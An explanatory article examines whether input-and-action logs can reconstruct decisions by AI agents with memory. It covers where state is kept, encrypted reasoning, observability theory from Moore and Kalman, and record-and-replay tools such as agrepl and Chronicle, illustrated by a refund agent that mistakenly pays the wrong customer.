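# Can Input and Action Logs Reconstruct the Decisions of AI Agents with Internal Memory?

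## What an agent's log contains and where its memory is kept

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its actions at each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, and operate web browsers, and they commonly log what the agents do. An input-output log records what entered and left some part of the system. After something goes wrong, people use the log to try to reproduce the agent's decision, or at least to understand it. But an action can depend on information the agent carried over from earlier steps, and the log may not contain that information.

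Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds and keeps a notes file. A customer named Anna Berg writes that her kettle arrived broken. The agent opens its notes, finds a line it wrote three weeks earlier ("Berg: account 4417"), and refunds the last order on account 4417, which belongs to a different Berg. The shop's log contains only the customer's message and the call to the payment system. Nothing in the message points to account 4417. Based on the log alone, the refund could be a random slip, a fault in the payment software or fraud. The note suggests that the agent confused two customers with the same surname.

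Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude models, describes a real arrangement much like this one. In its example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude requests a listing of a memory directory, which holds one file of customer service guidelines and another of refund policies, and then asks for the guidelines. The developer's application receives each request, performs the read and sends back the result, so a log kept there would hold the note. The imaginary shop lost the note because it logged only at the outer edge of the system.

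### The model and the software around it

The model in most current agents is a neural network that processes text. Its *weights* are the numbers that training has set. Text enters as *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word, and as the network processes them it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, the *activations*. At the end comes a score for every token that could follow. *Sampling* turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token; the software appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

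$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*. At a low temperature the top-scoring token nearly always wins, and a higher one spreads the choice more widely. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator: the same seed, applied to the same scores by the same software, gives the same draws.

Anyone who wants to repeat a run should have the seed and temperature in the log, but customers of commercial models cannot always choose these values. Google offers a seed setting for its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to how Claude models reason before they answer, lists more than a dozen recent models that reject any non-default temperature. In the version of the interface dated October 21, 2026, any request that includes a temperature setting, even the default, returns an error.

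The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. The harness provides much of what looks like the model's own memory. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", so a second request carries over nothing from the first unless someone supplies it again. *Internal state* here means anything the agent as a whole carries over from earlier steps that can affect later actions, wherever it is stored.

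### Where an agent carries information between steps

The *context window* is the most direct place for an agent to keep memory. OpenAI defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting input, output and reasoning. The harness keeps adding messages and tool results, and the model processes the accumulated text at each step. A log of full prompts captures this text, but a log of new messages misses any trimming or rewriting of earlier ones. The serving software usually also caches intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed, to avoid computing them again. Hardly any log includes this cache, but someone with the tokens and the weights can recompute it, at least approximately.

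A *memory store* consists of files, notes or a database outside the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, starts every session with a fresh context window, and two kinds of file carry information between sessions: instructions that the user writes and notes that Claude writes for itself. If the agent fetches a note through a tool, a harness log normally records the fetch. If the harness automatically inserts the note into the prompt, only a log of full prompts will show it.

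If a log records only a memory file's name, an investigator may not be able to tell what the model read, because the file may have changed since. In the Claude apps, memory files change during a conversation, and, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can edit or delete each one. Even if the file is unchanged, the memory tool's description says that a view truncates text files longer than 16,000 characters, so the model may have seen only the first part. In an example from *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent edited a file after a clipped view had left out a line it needed to change, and the next test failed.

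The same paper distinguishes three things that are all called "memory": the information later steps require, the information the memory system retains, and the information the agent can access through its permitted tools. In the refund case, the agent required Anna Berg's account number, but its notes retained the other Berg's number, and that was the one it could access.

*Context compaction* replaces a long stretch of context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. If the harness writes the summary in plain text, it can log it like any other prompt. Providers now also offer to compact context on their own servers. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", which it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Context Compaction* also describes a single opaque item, which preserves prior reasoning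 and a compacted record of the turns but drops verbose tool output. A harness that logged everything before the compaction still has the old text, but its operator cannot tell how much of that text the opaque item preserves. A note that arrived as tool output could lose its exact wording during compaction and still influence later steps through the summary.

Agents that play games or control robots often store their memory as numbers instead of text. A recurrent network keeps a vector $h_t$ and updates it at every step from the previous vector and the new observation, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The log of a robot's run typically contains camera frames, sensor readings and motor commands, but not $h_t$. Someone with the weights, the starting vector and every observation since the start could recompute $h_t$, but a log that begins halfway through the run doesn't include the vector at that point.

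Some of these agents also plan with a *learned world model*, a network trained to predict what the environment will do next. The agent tries out sequences of actions in the model, compares the predicted results and takes the first action of the best sequence. The log normally contains the action taken but not the rejected sequences or their predicted values. If the agent keeps part of the plan for the next step, that part is also internal state.

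Finally, an agent may keep learning while in use, so that its experience changes its weights. An ordinary log then contains the experience but not the resulting weights, and a model name in the log no longer identifies the exact model that ran. The operator would need to save copies of the weights, or every update in order.

### Inputs and outputs of what?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, and points out that the model and each part of the surrounding software have inputs and outputs of their own. To a customer who sees only messages and refunds, the refund agent read its note internally, and the note is hidden state. At the boundary between the harness and the model, the same event is a model output (a request for the file) followed by a model input (the file's text). Knowing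 that an agent's inputs and outputs were logged is therefore of little use without knowing at which boundary they were recorded.

In practice three parties can keep a log, and each is in a position to record different things.

| | User | Operator of the harness | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the prompt |
| The note the agent read | No | Yes | Yes, as part of the prompt |
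| Instructions the provider adds | No | No | Yes |
| Full chain of thought | No | Often only a summary or an encrypted copy | Yes |
| Who edited the notes file, and when | No | Yes, if the store keeps versions | No, if the store is the operator's |
| Activations | No | No | Possible, but not routine |

The third row is easy to overlook. When a developer switches on Claude's memory tool, Anthropic adds an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input. The added text, in capital letters, tells the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else. A log of what the developer's application sent will lack this text, even though it helps explain why the agent opened its notes. Anthropic publishes the wording, which is useful if the investigator can find the version in use that day. The settings for how hard the model should think also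 become part of the prompt, according to Anthropic's advice on caching.

Users sometimes have information that nobody else has. Ezell and colleagues mention the permissions a user has granted, browser settings and the software libraries on the user's machine. They also describe a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

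A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is both operator and provider, so it could log at all of these boundaries. Most of the difficulty arises when the operator and provider are separate.

### State and reasoning that stay with the provider

Several providers can store the conversation so the harness doesn't have to resend it. With OpenAI, the harness can send a new message with the identifier of the previous response, and the server supplies the rest. The harness's log of that request then contains the identifier in place of the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default, but items attached to a longer-lived "conversation" object are exempt from that limit, and developers can turn storage off. As of June 2026, Google stored interactions for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. Google's identifier retrieves only the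 history of inputs and outputs. The harness must send the tools, system instruction and settings such as temperature with each request, so a complete record of one step requires both parties' logs. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, so the provider's side of their record may never exist.

The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, is harder to obtain. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns the raw text. The developer receives either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. The response also includes a "signature" containing the full reasoning in encrypted form. During a tool-using turn, the harness must send both back unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning into the model's next prompt.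 A complete harness log can therefore contain reasoning that influenced the next action but that the log's owner cannot read. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a personal blog post by McCanna, describes opening Claude Code's session logs to inspect the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text.

OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. OpenAI does not return raw reasoning from its hosted models either. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that, as of June 2026, developers got a summary only if they asked for one. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes encrypted representations of the model's reasoning. When a Gemini 3 model calls a tool, the harness must send these back or the request fails.

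Whether old reasoning counts as internal state depends on the model. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 start each new turn without the reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models receive it again. Anthropic's more recent models also keep earlier reasoning, while its older ones do not. An investigator therefore needs to know the exact model and settings to determine what was in the prompt. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception to the secrecy, since developers can see their raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, so a log should still show what the harness removed and when.

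Encryption also limits what an outsider can do with a log. Reasoning blocks from four of Anthropic's recent models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. On its newest models, Anthropic also checks that the conversation before a block hasn't changed, so a request can fail if an investigator deletes the note about account 4417 and sends the rest back unchanged.

### Playing back, recomputing and explaining

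Reconstructing a decision can mean any of three things, and a log that is useful for one can be useless for another.

*Playback* re-runs the harness without running the model. A program supplies the recorded responses of the model and the tools. Playback succeeds if the harness makes the same calls with the same arguments in the same order and ends in the same state. In the shop's case, the harness receives the recorded instruction to refund account 4417 and makes the call to refund it, whether or not anyone kept the note. Playback would expose a harness that swapped two account numbers after the model had answered correctly, but it cannot show why the model chose the account.

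Recomputing means running the model again, and it takes two forms. *Re-execution* gives the model the recorded inputs and lets it generate new output. The strict test is whether it produces the same tokens, and a looser one is whether it takes the same action. *Forced re-execution* runs the model over the recorded text, including its own outputs, to recompute the activations. It succeeds if the activations match those of the original run to within a stated tolerance, which is hard to check if nobody saved the originals. Both forms need the weights and the complete prompt, including the note, because without the note the model's input would differ from the original.

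Explaining the refund means saying what it depended on, which requires a claim about what the agent would have done under different conditions. An investigator can test that claim by *resampling*, which means restarting the model many times from one point in the recorded run, both with the note and without it. If the agent picks account 4417 in nearly every run with the note and in almost none without it, the note made the difference. An exact recomputation would only produce the same refund again, leaving open whether the note or the shared surname was to blame. Resampling does not require reproducing the original run token for token, as long as the model and the prompt are close enough to the originals to give similar frequencies. It may not give the customer a full explanation, however. If the agent picks the wrong account in six runs out of ten with the note and in one out of ten without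 it, the note made the error more likely, but what happened to Anna Berg's refund was also partly chance.

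## Theory: when a record of inputs and actions fixes the internal state

The same two equations describe a refund agent with a notes file and a robot with a recurrent network. Let $s_t$ be the agent's internal state at step $t$, $x_t$ the input it receives, $a_t$ its action, and $e_t$ the random draws it makes during the step. Then

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t, e_t), \qquad a_t = g(s_t, x_t, e_t).$$

The function $f$ updates the state and $g$ produces the action. The refund agent's notes are part of $s_t$ if the equations describe the whole agent, and part of $x_t$ if the equations describe only the model.

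### Four conditions for recomputing a run

An investigator can recover every state and action in a run if they can execute $f$ and $g$, know the starting state $s_0$, and have a log of every input and random draw. Executing $f$ and $g$ requires the weights and the harness software, but the investigator doesn't need to understand how they work.

The proof is by induction. The investigator knows the initial state $s_0$. Suppose they know the state $s_t$ at some step $t$. The log contains $x_t$ and $e_t$, so they can compute the action $a_t$ from $g$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$ from $f$. Starting from $s_0$, they can repeat this to find the state at every step the log covers.

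The proof doesn't use the recorded actions, but they are still worth keeping as a check. If the recomputed action at step 40 differs from the recorded one, at least one of the four conditions had failed by then. A match is weaker evidence that the conditions held, because an error in the state may not have affected any action yet.

The investigator also doesn't have to simulate the outside world, because the log already contains the world's responses as inputs. This only works as long as the investigator changes nothing. If the investigator deletes the note about account 4417, the agent may query the payment system about some other account, and the log doesn't contain a reply to that query.

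### An unknown starting state

Many logs begin partway through a run, so the starting state is missing. How much this matters depends on how long the agent's state preserves old information. Suppose the state is a single number with the update rule $s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + x_t$. If an investigator's guess at the starting value is off by 1, the error falls to 0.5 after one step and to less than 0.001 after ten, so a short stretch of log is enough to recover the state almost exactly. With the rule $s_{t+1} = s_t + x_t$, the error stays at 1. A notes file behaves more like the second rule, since a line stays there until something overwrites it.

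The recorded actions can help because they are evidence about the state that produced them. In a 1956 paper on thought experiments with sequential machines, the mathematician Edward Moore studied how much such evidence can reveal about a machine's state. A sequential machine has a finite number of states, each of which emits an output symbol. Each input symbol moves the machine to a new state or leaves it where it is. The experimenter has the full transition table, feeds in a string of inputs, and tries to infer from the outputs which state the machine started in.

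A single short experiment can sometimes identify the state a machine started in. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes a three-state machine that responds to the input string *aab* with the output 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on its starting state.

Moore showed that a record of inputs and actions can also fail to identify the starting state, even if every pair of states behaves differently on some input. For example, suppose a robot is holding a red key, a blue key or nothing. When told to open the red or blue box, it does so if it has the matching key, and otherwise drops whatever it is holding. One command is enough to tell any two of the three starting states apart, but no sequence of commands can distinguish all three. If the first command is "red" and the box stays shut, the robot is now empty-handed whether it started with the blue key or with nothing,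 so its later actions can't reveal which.

The state at the end of an experiment is easier to determine. Moore proved that for a known machine with $n$ states that all behave differently, some experiment of at most $n(n-1)/2$ inputs reveals the machine's final state. But someone reading an incident log did not choose the inputs, and usually wants the state just before a bad decision in the middle of the run. A saved copy of the agent from that moment would help a lot, because they could duplicate it and try "red" on one copy and "blue" on the other.

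The engineer Rudolf Kalman developed the corresponding theory for systems whose state is a list of numbers and whose equations are linear. Kalman, in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, describes outputs as many-to-one functions of the state, meaning that different states can give the same output. One output is therefore rarely enough, but a series of them may be. Take a system with $n$ numbers in its state and the equations

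$$s_{t+1} = F s_t + G x_t, \qquad a_t = H s_t,$$

where $F$, $G$ and $H$ are known matrices. After the investigator subtracts the known effect of the inputs, the outputs are $Hs_0$, $HFs_0$, $HF^2s_0$ and so on. The system is *observable* if these equations have only one solution for $s_0$, which is the case exactly when the matrix formed by stacking $H, HF, \dots, HF^{n-1}$ has rank $n$.

For example, the state of a cart might consist of its position and speed, with position as the only output. Two readings a second apart give the speed, so the cart is observable. If the state also includes a battery temperature that never affects the motion, no log of positions, however long, will reveal that temperature. An agent's state may well contain information of this sort, such as a note that has not influenced any action so far.

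### A missing input

If the log lacks the input at some step, the induction stops there and every later state is uncertain. A complete log includes inputs that are easy to overlook, such as the system clock time and the order in which parallel tool calls returned.

A single missing entry in a log can change how all the later entries should be read. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of agents that operate spacecraft, contains pairs of tasks that differ in one past event. In a pair about a supply line, the current request, the available actions and 29 of the 30 earlier turns are the same. Turn 7 records that the line was successfully connected in one version, and in the other it records a plan to connect the line that nobody carried out. The correct action differs between the two versions, and the agent cannot tell from its feedback whether the line is connected.

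An investigator whose log lacked turn 7 could not tell which of the two tasks the agent faced, or whether its action was right. The action would be poor evidence of the task, because an agent that behaves as though the connection exists may have read in turn 7 that it does, or may have read about the plan and misremembered it.

### Random draws that nobody recorded

Suppose an agent begins a task by privately picking plan A or plan B with equal chance. Under plan A it opens a certain file with probability 0.9, and under plan B with probability 0.2. The log shows that it opened the file. Out of 1,000 such runs, about 500 follow plan A, and 450 of those open the file. The other 500 follow plan B, and 100 of those open it. So 450 of the 550 runs with an opened file followed plan A:

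$$P(A \mid \text{opened}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

Even with the agent's software, its starting state and all its inputs, the investigator may only be able to conclude that plan A was 82% likely, because a run under plan B could have produced exactly the same log. If they conclude "plan A" in every such case, they will be wrong about 18% of the time. Logging the random number the agent used to choose its plan removes this uncertainty. For example, if the agent picks plan A whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5, and the log contains 0.31, the agent picked plan A.

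Further actions can also help identify the plan. The opened file makes plan A 4.5 times as likely as plan B. A second action that favors plan A just as strongly, and that is independent of the first once the plan is fixed, would raise the odds to about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. But if both plans lead to the same actions with the same probabilities, the probability of each plan stays at 50% no matter how long the log is.

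### Language models read their own draws back

A language model's internal state is easier to recover than most, even though the model makes a random draw for every token it writes, because the software appends each chosen token to the text and the model reads it back. Suppose the next token will be "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the random-number generator returns 0.31, which selects "A". Every later computation depends on the token "A", not on 0.31, and a log of the model's tokens contains that token.

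In terms of the two equations, the state is the text so far, and the draw affects the next state only through the output:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, x_t, a_t),$$

which is the old text with the new input and the new token added. An investigator who has the recorded outputs can therefore go through the same induction without the draws. For a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the activations at position $i$ are

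$$h_i = H_\theta(w_1, \dots, w_i),$$

with no random term. A complete token record plus the weights thus determines the activations, up to small rounding differences between runs. This is why forced re-execution does not need the seed. Ordinary re-execution does need it, because there the model draws its tokens afresh.

A language model therefore cannot pick plan A through an unrecorded random choice. Until it writes something, its activations depend only on the text it has processed, so running it on that text again will reproduce any leaning toward plan A. Chance can decide between the plans only through the selection of a token, such as the first word of a plan in the chain of thought or the name of the file to open.

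The argument requires every token the model processed, including the provider's added instructions and the full chain of thought. An operator who receives only a summary of the reasoning must, as in the 82% example, use a visible action as evidence about a draw they cannot see. If the harness generates several candidate answers and keeps one, the kept answer is enough to recompute what the model did afterwards, but explaining why the harness chose it also requires the discarded answers.

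### World-model agents keep their draws inside

Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model and use it to play games or control robots, works differently. At each step a recurrent network $r$ updates a vector $h_t$. From this vector and the new observation $x_t$, the agent computes probabilities for a compact code that describes the scene, and it draws the code $z_t$ at random. The action depends on both the vector and the code:

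$$h_t = r(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid h_t, z_t).$$

Here $q$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities the networks assign to codes and actions, and $\sim$ means a random draw. The code $z_t$ feeds into the next vector $h_{t+1}$, but the agent never outputs it. A log of camera frames and motor commands therefore omits the random draw of $z_t$ at every step, and each omitted draw can affect all later states.

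An investigator with the weights can still estimate what the draws were. Given the log, the probability of a whole sequence of codes is proportional to

$$\prod_t q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

In practice, the investigator could run the network many times over the recorded frames and commands, drawing new codes each time and giving more weight to runs in which the recorded commands were probable. This gives a probability for each possible state, like the 82% for plan A but with far more possibilities.

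The range is narrow when each frame almost determines its code, because the missing draws then hardly matter. It can be wider when an object has gone behind a door, because different runs may place the object differently, and the log may not show which version the agent acted on. Operators can avoid the problem by logging the codes. They could also make the agent take the most probable code instead of drawing one, though that changes its behavior somewhat.

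### Working without the agent's software

Outside investigators often have a log but neither the weights nor the harness, so they have to infer $f$ and $g$ as well as the state. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown sequential machine. However long the experiment runs, a different machine could use a counter to behave identically for that many steps and then do something else on the next one.

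A limit on the machine's size helps in principle, because if two machines with $n$ states each ever behave differently from their starting states, they do so after some string of at most $2n-2$ inputs. This bound is no use for a language model, though, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and each could put the model in a different state.

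An incident log is also much less informative than an experiment, because it covers only the inputs that happened to arrive. A program that approves or rejects a refund based on ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible sets of answers. A log that contains 100 of them leaves 924 untested, so $2^{924}$ different approval rules are consistent with the log.

Two agents that match only on the logged inputs may treat the next customer differently. In the shop's case, one agent might look up the surname in its notes, while another always picks the lowest account number under that surname. Both could have refunded account 4417. An investigator could tell them apart by inventing a customer whose notes point to an account other than the lowest-numbered one. If two agents match on all possible inputs, no such test exists, and anyone who only wants to predict behavior can treat them as the same agent.

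John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that behavior on all inputs determines the smallest machine that can produce it. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same results after both. Each group of equivalent histories corresponds to one state of the smallest machine, so the number of groups is the number of states the machine needs. A turnstile that unlocks after one coin and ignores further coins needs only two states, "no coin yet" and "at least one coin", because it behaves the same after two coins as after five.

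For a language-model agent, hardly any two histories are equivalent while their text is still in the context window, because a user could later ask for the exact wording of the first message. Many histories become equivalent once the harness replaces the text with a summary.

Behavior on all inputs fixes the smallest machine that could produce it, but it does not show how the actual machine is built, which may be larger. Calude and colleagues, who extend the method to machines with outputs and no fixed starting state, describe a two-state machine that emits 0 in both states and always stays in the state where it starts. A one-state machine that emits 0 behaves identically. They also draw two ten-state machines that behave the same, although neither one's transitions map onto the other's.

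Linear systems have the same limitation. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that when a linear system starts at rest, the relation between its inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal. The battery temperature from the earlier example could be present or absent without changing that relation. If the system's equations do not change over time, the smallest version that fits the data is unique apart from the choice of coordinates.

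Kalman found that when the equations do change over time, the same input-output relation can fit both a system whose internal state settles down and one whose internal state is unstable. None of these theorems applies directly to neural networks, because neural networks are nonlinear. Kalman noted in 1963 that nothing was yet known about the nonlinear version of the problem.

### Simple learners that look like planners

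Psychologists and neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem with people and animals. They can record choices but want to know whether planning produced them. A popular tool is the *two-step task*, in which the subject first picks action A or action B. Action A usually leads to situation *a* and action B to situation *b*, but in 30% of trials the destinations are swapped. The subject then makes another choice and may get a reward. The chances of a reward drift over time.

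Suppose a subject picks A, lands in *b* through a rare swap, and gets a reward there. A learner that simply repeats rewarded actions will tend to pick A again, while a planner will tend to switch to B, because B usually leads to *b*. Researchers have treated this switching as a sign of planning.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several learners to see whether the sign is reliable. Most of the simulations used a simpler version of the task, with swaps in 20% of trials and no second choice. The chance of reward was 80% in one situation and 20% in the other, and these chances switched every 50 trials.

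One of the simulated agents used only the outcome of the previous trial. It learned to choose A after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or a failure in *a*. Another kept a running estimate of which situation was currently more rewarding, and had a preferred action for each possibility. Neither agent predicted where its actions would lead, yet both switched between actions in the same pattern as the planner.

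Even the plain learner that repeats rewarded actions appeared to show it on the simplified task. This was a statistical artifact that arose because the learner's preferences before a trial were correlated with how the trial went. The artifact disappeared when the analysis also accounted for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

Looking further back in the record identified the agent that used only the previous trial, since older trials had no influence on it. The agent with the running estimate was much harder to distinguish from the planner, because older trials influenced both in about the same way and both earned about the same number of rewards. Akam and colleagues could tell these two apart by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing how probable each model made them. The differences were small but clear in their simulations, which had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for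 each agent.

Human subjects usually complete around 200 trials. Real subjects may also mix strategies, and no fitted model is likely to match them exactly. The paper does not conclude that the earlier human studies were wrong, since those subjects had learned the task's structure in advance and had little time to pick up the shortcuts. The worry is greater for animals that train for a long time, and it seems at least as great for AI agents, which may train on far more examples than any animal.

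Akam and colleagues suggest changing the task so that A and B occasionally swap their usual destinations. A planner that tracks where the actions lead can adjust, but a fixed rule that picks the next action from the location of the last reward stops working. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version with such reversals and gives the subject an explicit cue when they happen. The reversals add inputs on which the two kinds of agent no longer behave alike.

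They also suggest looking at neural activity when behavior doesn't settle the question. The equivalent for an artificial agent is to examine its activations, which is how researchers found plans inside agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### How much of the past an agent has to keep

The idea of grouping equivalent histories also gives a measure of how much an agent has to remember. Mehrotra and colleagues call this measure the *Execution Information Requirement*. Imagine a cut in the run after step $t$. Let $y$ be a possible history before the cut, $u$ a possible sequence of inputs after it, and $Z_t$ any information the agent will receive separately, such as the task description. Let $F_t(y, u; Z_t)$ be the correct outputs from then on. Two histories $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent if

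$$F_t(y, u; Z_t) = F_t(y', u; Z_t) \quad \text{for every allowed } u.$$

If the possible histories fall into $N_t$ groups, the requirement is

$$\mathrm{EIR}_t = \log_2 N_t \ \text{bits}.$$

In their example, a coding agent is looking for the cause of a time zone bug, and its exploration has six possible histories. The agent then only has to say which file to edit and whether the corrected function should return a time with a time zone attached. Two of the histories follow different paths but lead to the same answer, which is to edit `dates.py` and attach the time zone. A third leads to the same file but no time zone. The six histories lead to four different answers, so the agent has to carry forward $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

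An agent with less memory than that would end up in the same state after two histories that require different answers, so it would get at least one of them wrong. Memory here includes any files or notes the agent can still retrieve.

How much information an agent must keep depends heavily on what later steps may need. Suppose an agent has seen sixteen numbers, each between 0 and 9,999. If a later step may need any of them, the agent has to keep all sixteen, which takes about 213 bits. If later steps need only the last four digits of their sum, about 13 bits are enough.

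The measure is also a worst case, since it requires a correct answer for every allowed history and future. An agent may succeed on a particular run by luck despite having too little memory, or fail despite having plenty because it kept the wrong information, as the refund agent did with its note about the other Berg.

Investigators could use a similar count to decide what a saved snapshot of an agent has to contain. Because they want to reproduce the agent's mistakes too, they would have to replace the correct outputs in $F_t$ with whatever the agent would actually do. A snapshot that distinguishes all the resulting groups is enough to continue the run from the cut, given the later inputs and random draws, but it may not be enough to explain how the agent reached that point. In the time zone example, the two bits are enough to finish the repair correctly, but they do not show which of the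 two paths led the agent to `dates.py`.

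## Tests of tools that record and play back agent runs

Programmers recorded and replayed ordinary software long before anyone tried it with AI agents. ReVirt, a research system from 2002, ran a whole operating system inside a virtual machine so that investigators could replay a break-in instruction by instruction. It started from a copy of the machine's disk and logged only the data that came in from outside, such as keystrokes and network packets, and the exact moments at which events such as timer signals interrupted the machine. During replay the machine recomputed everything else, including its own output. Logging slowed the tested workloads by at most 8%.

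Mozilla's debugger rr, built to find faults in Firefox, applies the same idea to a group of programs on an ordinary Linux computer. It logs the operating system's responses to the programs and the timing of interruptions. Replay then restores the programs' memory almost exactly. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) explains that this works because processors are mostly deterministic, so a program that gets the same inputs at the same moments goes through the same states. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) reports reasonably low overhead for programs that do little in parallel.

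Playback tools for agents use this method, except that they treat the model as part of the outside world. They rerun only the harness and feed it the model's recorded text instead of running the model again.

### Recording a run and matching its requests

During the original run, the tool intercepts everything the harness receives that it could not have computed itself. agentrr, a software package for debugging agents, records every model call, tool call, clock reading and random draw. For the refund agent, such a log might contain, in order, a clock reading, the model's request to open the notes, the text of the notes, the model's instruction to refund account 4417, and the payment system's confirmation.

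To play the run back, a developer starts the same harness from the same state. When the harness sends its first request, the tool finds the matching entry in the log and returns the stored response. The harness processes this response as if it had just arrived, then sends the next request. If no entry matches, a strict tool stops, because any stored response would belong to a different request.

The argument that playback reproduces the run is the same induction as before, with the harness as the machine and the recorded responses as its inputs. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proves a version of it for a system that controls what agents may do. If the software is deterministic and no hidden input reaches it, playback ends with the same result and the same changes to stored data. The guarantee does not cover uncaptured nondeterministic input, nor does it imply that the outside world is the same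 as it was during the original run.

Tools differ in what they accept as a match. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the entire request to the model, including the system message, the tool definitions and the required output format. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the request no longer matches. If an agent sends the same request twice and gets two different answers, the hash alone can't determine which answer to play back. Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, a documentation page for another tool, describes the usual solution: the first request gets the first recorded answer, the second gets the second, and a third counts as a divergence.

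*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses a looser rule. Developers name each type of call, and the third call under a name gets the third response recorded under that name. Playback fails if the harness makes more or fewer calls under any name than the log contains, but this check misses changes in order that leave the counts the same. Loosening the rule avoids stopping some playbacks over harmless differences but also lets some real differences through.

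### Why agrepl gets a perfect score

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) tests agrepl, an open-source command-line tool that records an agent's network traffic. All of the traffic passes through a proxy, which saves each exchange with a model or an outside service. The agent's own code needs no changes. To play back a run, the tool runs the original command again with no network access and finds each recorded response using a key from a matching function, $K(s)$. Mudasiru proves that playback is deterministic under the paper's model of agent execution. Some web message headers change on every request, so a separate comparison function separates meaningful header differences from noise.

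Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 across five workloads and 250 replays, with a median time per step 98.3% lower than in the original runs.

Both numbers follow largely from agrepl's design. Its project page describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution." The model doesn't run during replay, so fidelity measures how well the replayed run agrees with the recording when the recording supplies the model's answers. It doesn't measure whether the model would give the same answers again. A deterministic harness that gets the same answers will take the same steps on every playback. The score is still a useful check on the tool, because a proxy that dropped an exchange or served the wrong one would probably have caused some playbacks to fail. Replay saves time mostly because reading a stored answer is faster than waiting for a model to write one.

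Chawla and Koul acknowledge the same point about Chronicle. It reproduced six recorded failures identically in 20 repetitions, but the runs had used a deterministic stand-in for the model from the start, and they call the result "partly by construction".

Replay scores drop when a live model takes over partway through a run. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems. Their tool, SymTrace, restarts the system, checks the position and content of each request, and serves recorded responses up to a chosen point, after which the model runs live. The original failure recurred in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% when the whole task was rerun from the start. It recurred in all three attempts for only 52.43% of the failures, even at temperature zero.

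### Levels of comparison

Whether two runs are "the same" depends on what is compared. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists five levels: the final decision, the set of tools the agent used, the order in which it used them, the arguments it passed to them, and the results they returned.

Suppose the refund agent handles Anna Berg's complaint twice. In the first run it searches its notes for "Berg" and refunds account 4417. In the second it searches for "Anna Berg" and refunds her account, 5082.

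| Level | First run | Second run | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refund | Refund | Yes |
| Set of tools | Notes search, payment | Notes search, payment | Yes |
| Order of tools | Search, then payment | Search, then payment | Yes |
| Arguments | "Berg"; account 4417 | "Anna Berg"; account 5082 | No |
| Results | Note on the other Berg; paid | Note on Anna Berg; paid | No |

At the first three levels the runs are identical, yet one of them paid the wrong customer.

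Khatchadourian applied the first three levels to 2,957 recorded runs. In this paper, "replay" means running the agent again with a live model, not playing back a recording. The agents did two jobs, investigating alerts about suspicious transactions and dealing with faulty financial data, with 50 invented cases for each. Each of the 12 configurations paired a model with a job. A case counted as repeated only if every run of it agreed.

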